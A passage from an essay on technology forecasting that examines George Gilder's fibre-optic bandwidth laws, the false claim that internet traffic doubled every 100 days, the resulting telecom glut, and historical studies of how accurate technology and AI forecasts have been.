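| Moore's law for chips | 18 months | 1.6 times | 16 times |

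Lengthening the doubling time from four months to six, as Gilder did, divides a six-year forecast by 64. Lengthening it from six months to Schmidt's twelve divides the forecast by 64 again. Any forecast from an exponential trend, in AI as much as in telecommunications, is just as sensitive to small errors in the doubling time.

Gilder defended the six-month figure by comparing two systems. The first, available in 1995, sent 4 wavelengths down a fibre at 620 megabits per second each. The second, which the manufacturer Corvis was selling by 2002, sent 280 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each. Cables also held six times as many fibres, and signals could travel 2,000 miles before they needed regenerating, up from 300. From these figures Gilder calculated an 11,000-fold advance in just over six years.

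The factors don't multiply to 11,000. The number of wavelengths rose 70-fold and the speed of each about 16-fold, so a single fibre could carry roughly 1,130 times as much. With six times as many fibres, a cable could carry about 6,800 times as much. Including the longer distance between regenerators brings the total to about 45,000, but greater distance makes a line cheaper without increasing its capacity. No other combination gives 11,000 either. The error matters less than it seems, because a 6,800-fold gain over the same period still means that cable capacity doubled about every six months. The capacity of a single fibre doubled every seven months or slightly more.

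Comparing the best equipment on sale in two different years can't establish how fast the world's total supply grew. The best evidence for that comes from one of the boom's main critics, Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T who later moved to the University of Minnesota. In *What caused the telecom crash*, he estimated that the miles of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while advances in WDM multiplied what each fibre could carry by 100. By his estimates, potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold in four years, doubling about every five and a half months, which is slightly faster than Gilder's revised law predicted.

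But companies could have had this capacity only by attaching the newest lasers and electronics to every fibre, which they never did. Schmidt's slower figure is probably closer to actual use, since Probe Research, the firm that confirmed it, had been studying internet traffic. Odlyzko estimated that demand on long-distance networks grew only about fourfold over the same four years.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

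Investors who paid for all this capacity relied on a separate claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. This claim was easy to confuse with Gilder's four-month law, which described network capacity rather than actual traffic.

The claim came from UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telecom company WorldCom. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traced its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites an industry report that traces the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, which gave journalists and analysts an official source to quote. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the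 only source for the figure in the government reports that used it.

People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its fibre as traffic. Odlyzko (2010) was later kinder to its executives in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. He concluded that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been describing capacity, and only UUNET's, while the press and public took them to mean the traffic of the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Robert Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither noticed the mistake.

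The misunderstanding can't excuse everything the company said. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. Two months later, O'Dell wrote in an email that traffic was doubling each year and capacity was growing eightfold.

Even the claim that UUNET's capacity grew eightfold a year fails a simple check. In early 2001 UUNET advertised enough 622-megabit lines to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Odlyzko worked backwards from this figure in *Internet growth myths* and found that at that growth rate, UUNET would have had only an eighth of a mile of such line at the end of 1994. He counted seven years of growth instead of six, but the correct answer, about one mile, is still impossibly short for a national network.

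### Odlyzko's arithmetic

The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months can be tested by projecting forward from a known level. Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the main internet backbone, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks, and published good measurements of its traffic. The backbone was then carrying about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, and almost 17-million-fold in the six years to the end of 2000. At that rate, the backbone would have been carrying about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000.

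Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate of the number online worldwide, that would be about 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night, enough for reasonably good video. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second. They typically connected for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second during that time. Over the whole day, that averages about 200 bits per second, roughly one seven-thousandth of what the claim required.

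Odlyzko and his AT&T colleague Kerry Coffman estimated how much traffic the US backbone actually carried. They extrapolated their figures for the years after 1994 from limited evidence, because the private companies that took over the backbone kept their traffic secret.

| December | Terabytes per month | Growth over the previous two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 4.4 times |
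| 1994 | 16.3 | 3.7 times |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92 times |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 3 to 5 times |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | about 4 times |

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year except in 1995 and 1996, when it doubled about every 112 days, so the famous claim had once been nearly true. Dreazen attributes the spurt to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a network for academics into a consumer service. That change could happen only once, but people in the industry kept quoting the growth rate from 1995 and 1996 for another four years.

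Other estimates were close to Odlyzko's. A joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey found growth of nearly 100% a year, and CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, said in 2001 that traffic had doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. The consulting firm RHK estimated a higher rate, about 200% a year, but doubling every 100 days would require more than 1,000%.

The spurt could also have misled a careful reader of the data. Gilder's *The Twenty Laws of the Telecosm* (2000) describes internet traffic as rising at least a thousandfold every five years. Traffic rose between 600-fold and 1,000-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 1999, so the description was nearly right for that period. But almost all the growth beyond annual doubling came in the first two years, and five more years of annual doubling would multiply traffic by only 32. An AI forecaster who fits a trend to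 a period that includes a one-off change runs the same risk, even though the fit may look excellent.

### Why the claim lasted

Many engineers knew that the 100-day figure was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked the network engineers on the mailing list what they had believed at the time, and *off-topic* divides those who replied into two groups. Newcomers at small companies had often taken the figure seriously because their own traffic was growing so fast. One recalled a thousandfold increase in two years. Veterans at large networks could tell it was wrong from the data they exchanged with UUNET and from what suppliers told them about equipment deliveries, but they said nothing in public.

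Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. Others found the claim useful because people didn't examine expansion plans closely if they believed internet traffic was exploding. The managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that total internet traffic grew tenfold a year, apparently unaware that AT&T's researchers had measured a doubling. When Odlyzko corrected them at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was in fact doubling, but the managers could get money from the corporation more easily if their service appeared to be falling behind.

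Competition made the claim harder to check. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve new lines. After competition arrived, Hecht writes, each carrier kept its figures secret, and none knew how fast the whole network was growing. Equipment shortages added to the confusion. They helped slow growth in 1997, and the burst of construction that followed looked like more evidence of exploding demand.

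### How the glut arose

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days made very large investments look reasonable. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, voice calls and private data lines each took up 45% of the bandwidth of US long-distance networks at the end of 1997, and the internet took up the other 10%. Voice was growing 10% a year and private lines 40%, while the internet was doubling yearly. At those rates, total demand would grow fourfold in four years, which is Odlyzko's estimate of the real increase. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, far more than the 500-fold rise in capacity.

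Executives and analysts also assumed that new capacity would create its own demand. In 1998 the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. An upgrade at SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, was close to a test of this assumption. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate. Between 1996 and early 2001 the link's capacity grew 165% a year, while its traffic grew at a steady 88%.

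Gilder's influence on investors grew with the boom. His monthly newsletter, launched in 1996, listed companies that he thought had adopted the right technologies. It had more than 70,000 subscribers by the end of 2000, and a share could rise more than 50% within an hour after he added it to the list. On 7 March 2000, the day he opened the fibre-optics industry's main conference, the NASDAQ index of mostly technology shares passed 5,000 for the first time. The index peaked later that week and ended the year at 2,470.

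Companies kept building for a while. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and that only 5% of installed fibre was active. Dreazen puts the active share in the United States at 2.7% a year later. Odlyzko estimated that companies wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and another $50 billion elsewhere, according to The Economist, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

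The share of unused, or "dark", fibre makes the mistake look bigger than it was. Gilder put that share at about a third of telephone fibre in 1993 and 60% in 1997, well before the glut. Most of the cost of a line goes on digging and rights of way, so it is sensible, according to Laser Focus World, to put hundreds of cheap strands in a trench and light them as needed.

Traffic is a better measure of the excess. Odlyzko estimated that US internet backbone traffic averaged 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, less than half of what one fully equipped fibre could carry. A single fibre could not have served the whole network, because the traffic had to reach many different places and networks need spare capacity for peaks and breakdowns. Even so, RHK's analyst estimated that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped for use.

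The network still lacked its "last mile", the connection from the long-distance lines to homes and offices. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes cables that lay unused within yards of the buildings they were meant to serve because the companies ran out of money before connecting them. Palumbo's *Gilder sees global "bandwidth economy" over fiber* (1996) had already reported Gilder's warning that the last mile would probably remain a challenge.

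Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two consecutive years, to about an eighth of their starting level. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network and was Gilder's favourite company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt. WorldCom followed that July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. Its bankruptcy was then the largest in American history.

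### Which forecasts came true

Gilder's most accurate forecasts were about which technologies would win. Besides WDM, he backed code-division multiple access (CDMA), which lets many mobile phones share frequencies by giving each conversation its own code. By 2002, a third of American mobile phones used it. He was also right that bandwidth would become abundant. Odlyzko, who was critical of the boom's growth figures, agreed that users would buy far more bandwidth than they filled, because they wanted quick responses. Gilder had meant something similar by "wasting" bandwidth.

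Gilder's vision of an all-optical network was only partly right. He expected light to replace electronic switches altogether, with each computer tuning in to its own wavelength as a radio tunes in to a station. Instead, WDM mostly increased the capacity of the links between electronic routers, which still direct the traffic.

Gilder's dates were usually too early. In his 1993 essay *Dark Fibers and Free Bandwidth*, he forecast an all-optical network with a bandwidth of 25 trillion hertz by the turn of the century. In March 2001, one of the more impressive laboratory results was 3 trillion bits per second over enough fibre to cross an ocean. Fibre did have the physical potential, though. *Recycled Fiber Optics*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports a later laboratory record of 101.7 trillion bits per second through a single fibre core.

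The same essay predicted that within a decade the most common personal computer would be a pocket-sized digital phone that recognised speech, navigated streets and collected mail and news. This describes a smartphone well, but such phones became widespread only after Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Schmidt said he listened closely to Gilder and then added five years, an adjustment that works well for this forecast.

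An announcement can seem to confirm a forecast's date, as happened with one of Gilder's shorter-range forecasts. In a 1994 article in Elon University's archive of predictions, he expected the telecom company MCI to offer links of 10 gigabits per second in 1995 and 40 in 1997. In January 1997, MCI announced that it was installing a 40-gigabit system between Chicago and St. Louis, made up of four 10-gigabit streams. But according to Hecht, the fastest single wavelength in commercial service in early 1998 carried 2.5 gigabits per second.

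Gilder also asserted that optical networks would deliver 8 petabits (8,000 trillion bits) per second by 2004. The number came from a calculation in his book *Telecosm*, and The Waynedale News' *History of Fiber Optics* reprints it. A cable with 864 fibres, each carrying a thousand wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second, would have a capacity of 8.6 petabits per second. Such a cable was technically conceivable, but it could have carried almost 29,000 times all US internet backbone traffic in late 2002.

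Gilder's forecasts about society failed most clearly. He expected the internet to quickly end television and the US Postal Service. In 1996 he predicted that within five years online learning would give the poorest children better educational opportunities than those of wealthy suburban pupils. Much viewing has moved to the internet, as he expected, but this took decades, and television and the Postal Service both survive.

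His method helps to explain these errors. In *Fiber Keeps Its Promise* he says he estimates how much computing power a product needs and the price at which it would become popular, then uses Moore's law to find the year when chips will be cheap enough. This gives the earliest date the product could succeed, but it leaves out habits, regulation and the cost of replacing what people already own. Gilder knew that 98% of American homes had a television and wrote that he would "pay no attention" to such objections. An AI forecaster would repeat the error by assuming that a model will take over a job in the first year it can do it.

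Gilder was also wrong about who would profit. His book named nine "stars of the telecosm", and *What happened to tech's biggest fan* (Futrelle, 2002) lists how far their shares fell between September 2000 and April 2002.

Global Crossing lost the most, 99%, followed by Avanex (97%), Level 3 (96%), and JDS Uniphase and Nortel (95% each). Lucent fell 88% and Broadcom 85%. The two best performers, Texas Instruments and Qualcomm, lost 49% and 34%.

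An investor who put equal sums into all nine would have lost 82%. Those who had followed Gilder since 1996 did better with Qualcomm, the main company behind CDMA. Its stock was still up more than 800% since he first recommended it.

Schmidt thought that Gilder's mistake was to assume that a surplus benefits the people who sell it, when it actually leads to ruthless price competition. Gilder's own law implied that the abundance he predicted would hurt companies that had borrowed to build networks. If the cost of carrying data halves every six months and competition forces prices down with it, a company must carry four times as much data each year to keep its revenue level. Prices actually fell 65% a year, so traffic would have had to grow almost threefold annually. It was only doubling, so a company that sold only long-distance capacity and kept its share of the traffic would have lost about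 30% of its revenue each year.

### Gilder's defence and the fate of the fibre

Gilder conceded to Rivlin that he had misjudged the commercial effects, but maintained that the technologies had done what he promised. He argued that visionaries often go broke while the people who inherit their infrastructure prosper, and he expected the crash to look like "a fairly trivial event" in hindsight. He blamed the bankruptcies on high interest rates and a deflation that crushed debtors, and denied that Global Crossing's main problem was a lack of demand. That explanation is weak. Tight credit may have decided when the companies failed, but lenders had good reason to withdraw because capacity had grown 500-fold and demand only fourfold.

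Gilder also said that he had known a crash was coming and had advised people in early 2000 to sell half their shares. By his own account, he gave this advice only in an online forum for subscribers and never in the newsletter, partly because he feared that a warning would set off a collapse. He had invested heavily in Global Crossing and lost his own fortune too, and he accepted blame for having "led a whole bunch of credulous people" to finance the construction.

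Traffic kept growing through the crash, though less quickly than before. RHK's analyst estimated that US internet traffic doubled in 2001 and rose 85% in 2002, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer then working at WorldCom, expected growth as low as 40% in 2003. If supply and demand were in balance at the end of 1997, potential capacity was about 125 times too large four years later. Demand would take seven years to catch up if it doubled every year, and over fourteen if it grew at 40%. This rough estimate treats the network as a single link and ignores later improvements in equipment, which would allow the same fibre to carry still more.

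The networks changed hands in bankruptcy at much lower prices. Dreazen expected carriers that had shed their debts in court to undercut those that had avoided bankruptcy. A group led by the investor Warren Buffett put $500 million into Level 3, which began using the money to buy weaker rivals. Some of the older equipment was obsolete. The owners of TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, switched it off in 2002 because its total capacity was about an eighteenth of what a single wavelength carried on the newest cables.

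Later history partly supports Gilder's view of who benefits. In *Pop*, a book on economic bubbles, Daniel Gross argues that Americans came to shop online, search with Google and send insurance claims to Bangalore largely because the infrastructure of the 1990s was already in place. He compares this with the telegraph boom of the 1840s and 1850s, which also ruined investors and left behind something useful. Traffic eventually far exceeded the forecasts that set off the investment frenzy, according to *The most important story of the last 30 years*, a retrospective in the trade magazine Lightwave.

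## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Gilder picked the right technologies but set most of his dates too early and misjudged the effects on business and daily life. Other forecasters have made the same mix of errors. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were proved about as accurate as predictions of change.

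### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes scored near the top, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

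About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in the other fields. Kay (1998) observes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only large area in which such a projection would have been too low. AI belongs to the field with the best record, but the boldest early forecasts about AI itself were among the least accurate.

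Kahn and Wiener were also far too sure of themselves. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) settles the meaning of this ambiguous statement using the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given each of the main hundred a probability above 83%. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time, so Kahn and Wiener's 45% is very poor by comparison.

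Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate over short horizons, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters put events too late as often as too early, so Gilder's early predictions are not typical. In a 2012 study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, also examined past forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she warned in that study against forecasts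 with no date, metric or checkable event.

### Why two reviews of futurists disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that nobody can predict so far ahead, so he commissioned the research group Arb to check how earlier forecasters had done. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because their fame didn't depend on correct predictions. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones.

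| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, third group left out | Share right, third group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also guessed how difficult each prediction was, based on how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Asimov was right on 48% of the difficult predictions and Clarke on 58%, but Heinlein on only 6%. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's record was impressive, Heinlein's was bad, and the overall record was good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

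In *Futurist predictions*, Luu judged forecasters much more harshly. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed he was 86% accurate, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu calculated the 7% from the Wikipedia list that the admirer cited as evidence.

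Part of the disagreement is about how to score predictions. Luu counts near misses as wrong, whereas Karnofsky leaves them out of his percentages. Luu also refuses to score a statement that something "may well" happen, since no outcome could prove it false, and found several such statements among Arb's successes. But the treatment of near misses can't explain much of the gap. Counting the whole third group as wrong lowers the three writers' combined share of correct predictions from 44% to 37%, which is still several times Kurzweil's score. Much of the difference probably comes from which forecasters were chosen and how literally each prediction was read.

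Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, so his record makes a better comparison. Volunteers rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky pooled all the votes and reported that "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one. Luu objects that pooling makes little sense when each volunteer rated a different selection of predictions. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true". The predictions did badly either way, but Karnofsky called Kurzweil's overall record "mediocre" to "fine" because the forecasts were so bold. Luu replies that boldness deserves credit only when the bold predictions come true. Kurzweil's successful predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

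Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what a track record has to show. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a 45% hit rate on surprising claims is enough to show that they can. Luu asks whether a reader should believe the same source's next prediction, and most of these futurists' records are not good enough for that. Luu's standard is better for judging a dated forecast of AGI, because people who plan around the date lose out if they act ten years too early.

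Scoring forecasts always involves some judgment. One reader of Karnofsky's post complained that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel was much less than fifty years away. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore an Asimov article. Of the ten predictions that could be matched to Arb's, the model gave seven the same score, and it was generally harsher than Arb.

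### Forty years to a chess champion

AI researchers made some of the best-known failed forecasts. In a November 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued (Simon and Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, 1958). He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, forty years after the talk (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). The theorem prediction took about as long to come true, even if we generously count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

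Simon never accepted that his predictions had failed. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that computers would eventually beat the best players, but his prediction included a date, which was thirty years too early.

Chess mattered because many early researchers believed that a program able to play it well would have captured the core of human thought. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, lists this belief among the reasons for their optimism, along with the expectation that scientists would soon understand how the mind works. Neither assumption held, and by the mid-1970s most researchers had become much more cautious.

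Simon's most famous claim is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face service, so he wasn't predicting that human work would end. But his forecast of what machines would be able to do was still wrong by a wide margin.

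The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecasts of machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. His wide ranges were better practice than Simon's single date, but the last range ended in 2004 and no such machine had been built by then.

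In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast put it 15 to 25 years away. They found no sign that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, as had been rumoured. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many people repeated this result.

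That last result came from a spreadsheet mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala now agree. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Good and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, either because they know more or because optimists are drawn to the work.

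### Forecasts that were far too low

People with a professional interest in the future tend to predict advances too early, but other people often predict them too late. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, after tracking down many old predictions, that educated people in any period almost always greatly underestimate what will become technically possible. Solar power and mobile phones are two well-measured cases of underestimation.

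In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, as The Economist recalled in 2024. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 40% a year through 2016. Year after year, the agency's main scenario showed annual installations staying roughly level, but they kept rising. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from existing policies and aren't forecasts. Governments did add subsidies, which excuses part of the error, but many readers used the numbers as forecasts.

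Cost projections were just as far off. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, an annual fall of 2.6% cuts the cost by about 23%, 6% cuts it by 46%, and 15% cuts it by 80%. Many energy models assumed a minimum price for solar or a limit on how fast it could spread, but its price fell below those minimums and it spread faster than those limits.

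AT&T received an equally poor forecast in the early 1980s, when it asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000 and was told about 900,000. According to a 1999 account in The Economist, the consultants had noted that handsets were heavy, batteries ran out quickly, coverage was patchy and calls cost too much. All of this was true at the time. But American subscribers alone passed 900,000 in 1987 and numbered about 109 million at the end of 2000, some 120 times the forecast. AT&T stayed out of the business for years, then paid about $12 billion for a mobile network in 1994.

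People with good information can still make this kind of mistake. Luu recalls that Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining a significant market share, although a decade earlier the company's leaders had foreseen the importance of the web in considerable detail. Ballmer and the consultants judged a product by its current faults and price, when its makers were fixing the faults and lowering the price every year.

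### How well simple trends predict costs

If experts can be wrong in both directions, a mechanical rule might do better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data available at a past date, used it to predict later costs and measured the error, repeating this for many starting dates and horizons.

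The best rule was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this law, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If x is that total, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where w measures how fast the industry learns. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as good.

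Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production to date. If x grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, roughly solar's record, w is about 0.32, and 40% yearly growth in total production lowers costs by about 10% a year. The rules differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Wright's law then predicts that the fall in costs will also speed up or slow down, while Moore's law predicts that it will continue at the same rate.

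Way and colleagues turned rules of this kind into probability ranges and checked them against the history of more than 50 technologies. The ranges are wider for forecasts further ahead and for technologies with a more irregular past. For solar power, this simple method would have served governments much better than the elaborate energy models.

These successes seem to conflict with the usual complaint about futurists, but that complaint concerns a different kind of forecast. Woudhuysen's *Back to the future again* reviews a book by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, who blames failed forecasts on wildly optimistic extrapolation from past trends. Nagy's team extrapolated the cost of an existing product, whereas futurists extrapolate from cost to what people will buy, and from there to how they will live. Each further step adds assumptions that price data cannot test. The sample also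 favours technologies that lasted long enough to leave good records. For AI, the tests support cautious projections of quantities such as the price of computing. They provide much less support for predictions of when a machine will be able to do a given job.

### Recurring causes of error

Forecasters often mistake a short burst of rapid growth for a lasting trend, as the telecom industry did with two exceptional years of internet traffic. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler listed the top speeds of human travel: 100 miles per hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon after. He invited readers to extend the series shortly before it stopped. Kurzweil made a similar mistake with computer chips around 2000, when manufacturers were briefly ahead of the industry's own schedule. Luu remembers that undergraduate courses at the time already taught that the pace couldn't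 last.

A trend can also hold for decades and still mislead forecasters. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams built a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Growth in coal output slowed sharply within about ten years of his first essay on the law. His forecast is an early version of the vertical curve some people now expect from AI, and it shows that a trend's close fit to past data reveals little about when the underlying process will change.

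Another error is to assume that people will want whatever technology can supply. In 1998, Dixon predicted that homes would have many telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. He was roughly right about the price, but people had no use for the extra lines, and mobile phones and broadband made even the first one less necessary. Kay gives the example of fully automated shops, which were technically feasible in 1998, but customers didn't want them.

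Many forecasts depend on a second technology that never arrives. In 1960 Clarke imagined huge factories extracting magnesium, copper and other metals from seawater, perhaps before the century ended. They were to run on cheap power from nuclear fusion, and without it they made no economic sense. The mobile phone forecast went wrong for the opposite reason, because the lighter batteries, cheaper chips and denser networks that phones needed did arrive.

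Forecasters may also have money at stake. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and predicted that one would exist by 1985. Luu judges that speech recognition became good enough for ordinary dictation, with heavy correction, only around 2013. A financial stake gives forecasters a reason to announce early dates and little reason to correct them. The same caution applies to AI companies that forecast the progress of their own models. A stake doesn't prove bad faith, since people tend to start companies because they already believe in the product.

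### Which forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of all forecasts. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, as Luu points out, and few people check the other 480. Forecasters can also change or deny their predictions later. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote at the start of a 1968 book that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, later changed this to "1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made any predictions.

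Critics also pick their examples selectively, favoring spectacular failures. Histories of AI often quote Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied it as soon as it appeared, and that the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky had been optimistic, but in 1967 he had made the much weaker claim that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

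Surveys give a fairer picture of what a field believed than public statements do. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Only 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, and concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year since the field began. So several founders were wildly overconfident in the 1950s and 1960s, but the field as a whole was not by 1972.

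People forget successful forecasts for a different reason: they come to look obvious. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list, but hardly anyone would now cite it as impressive. Scoring a complete list, or choosing the forecasters before looking at their results, reduces this bias, but the difficulty of the predictions must still be judged. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu admires the record but notes that this method would never predict a great change until it was already very likely.

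## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

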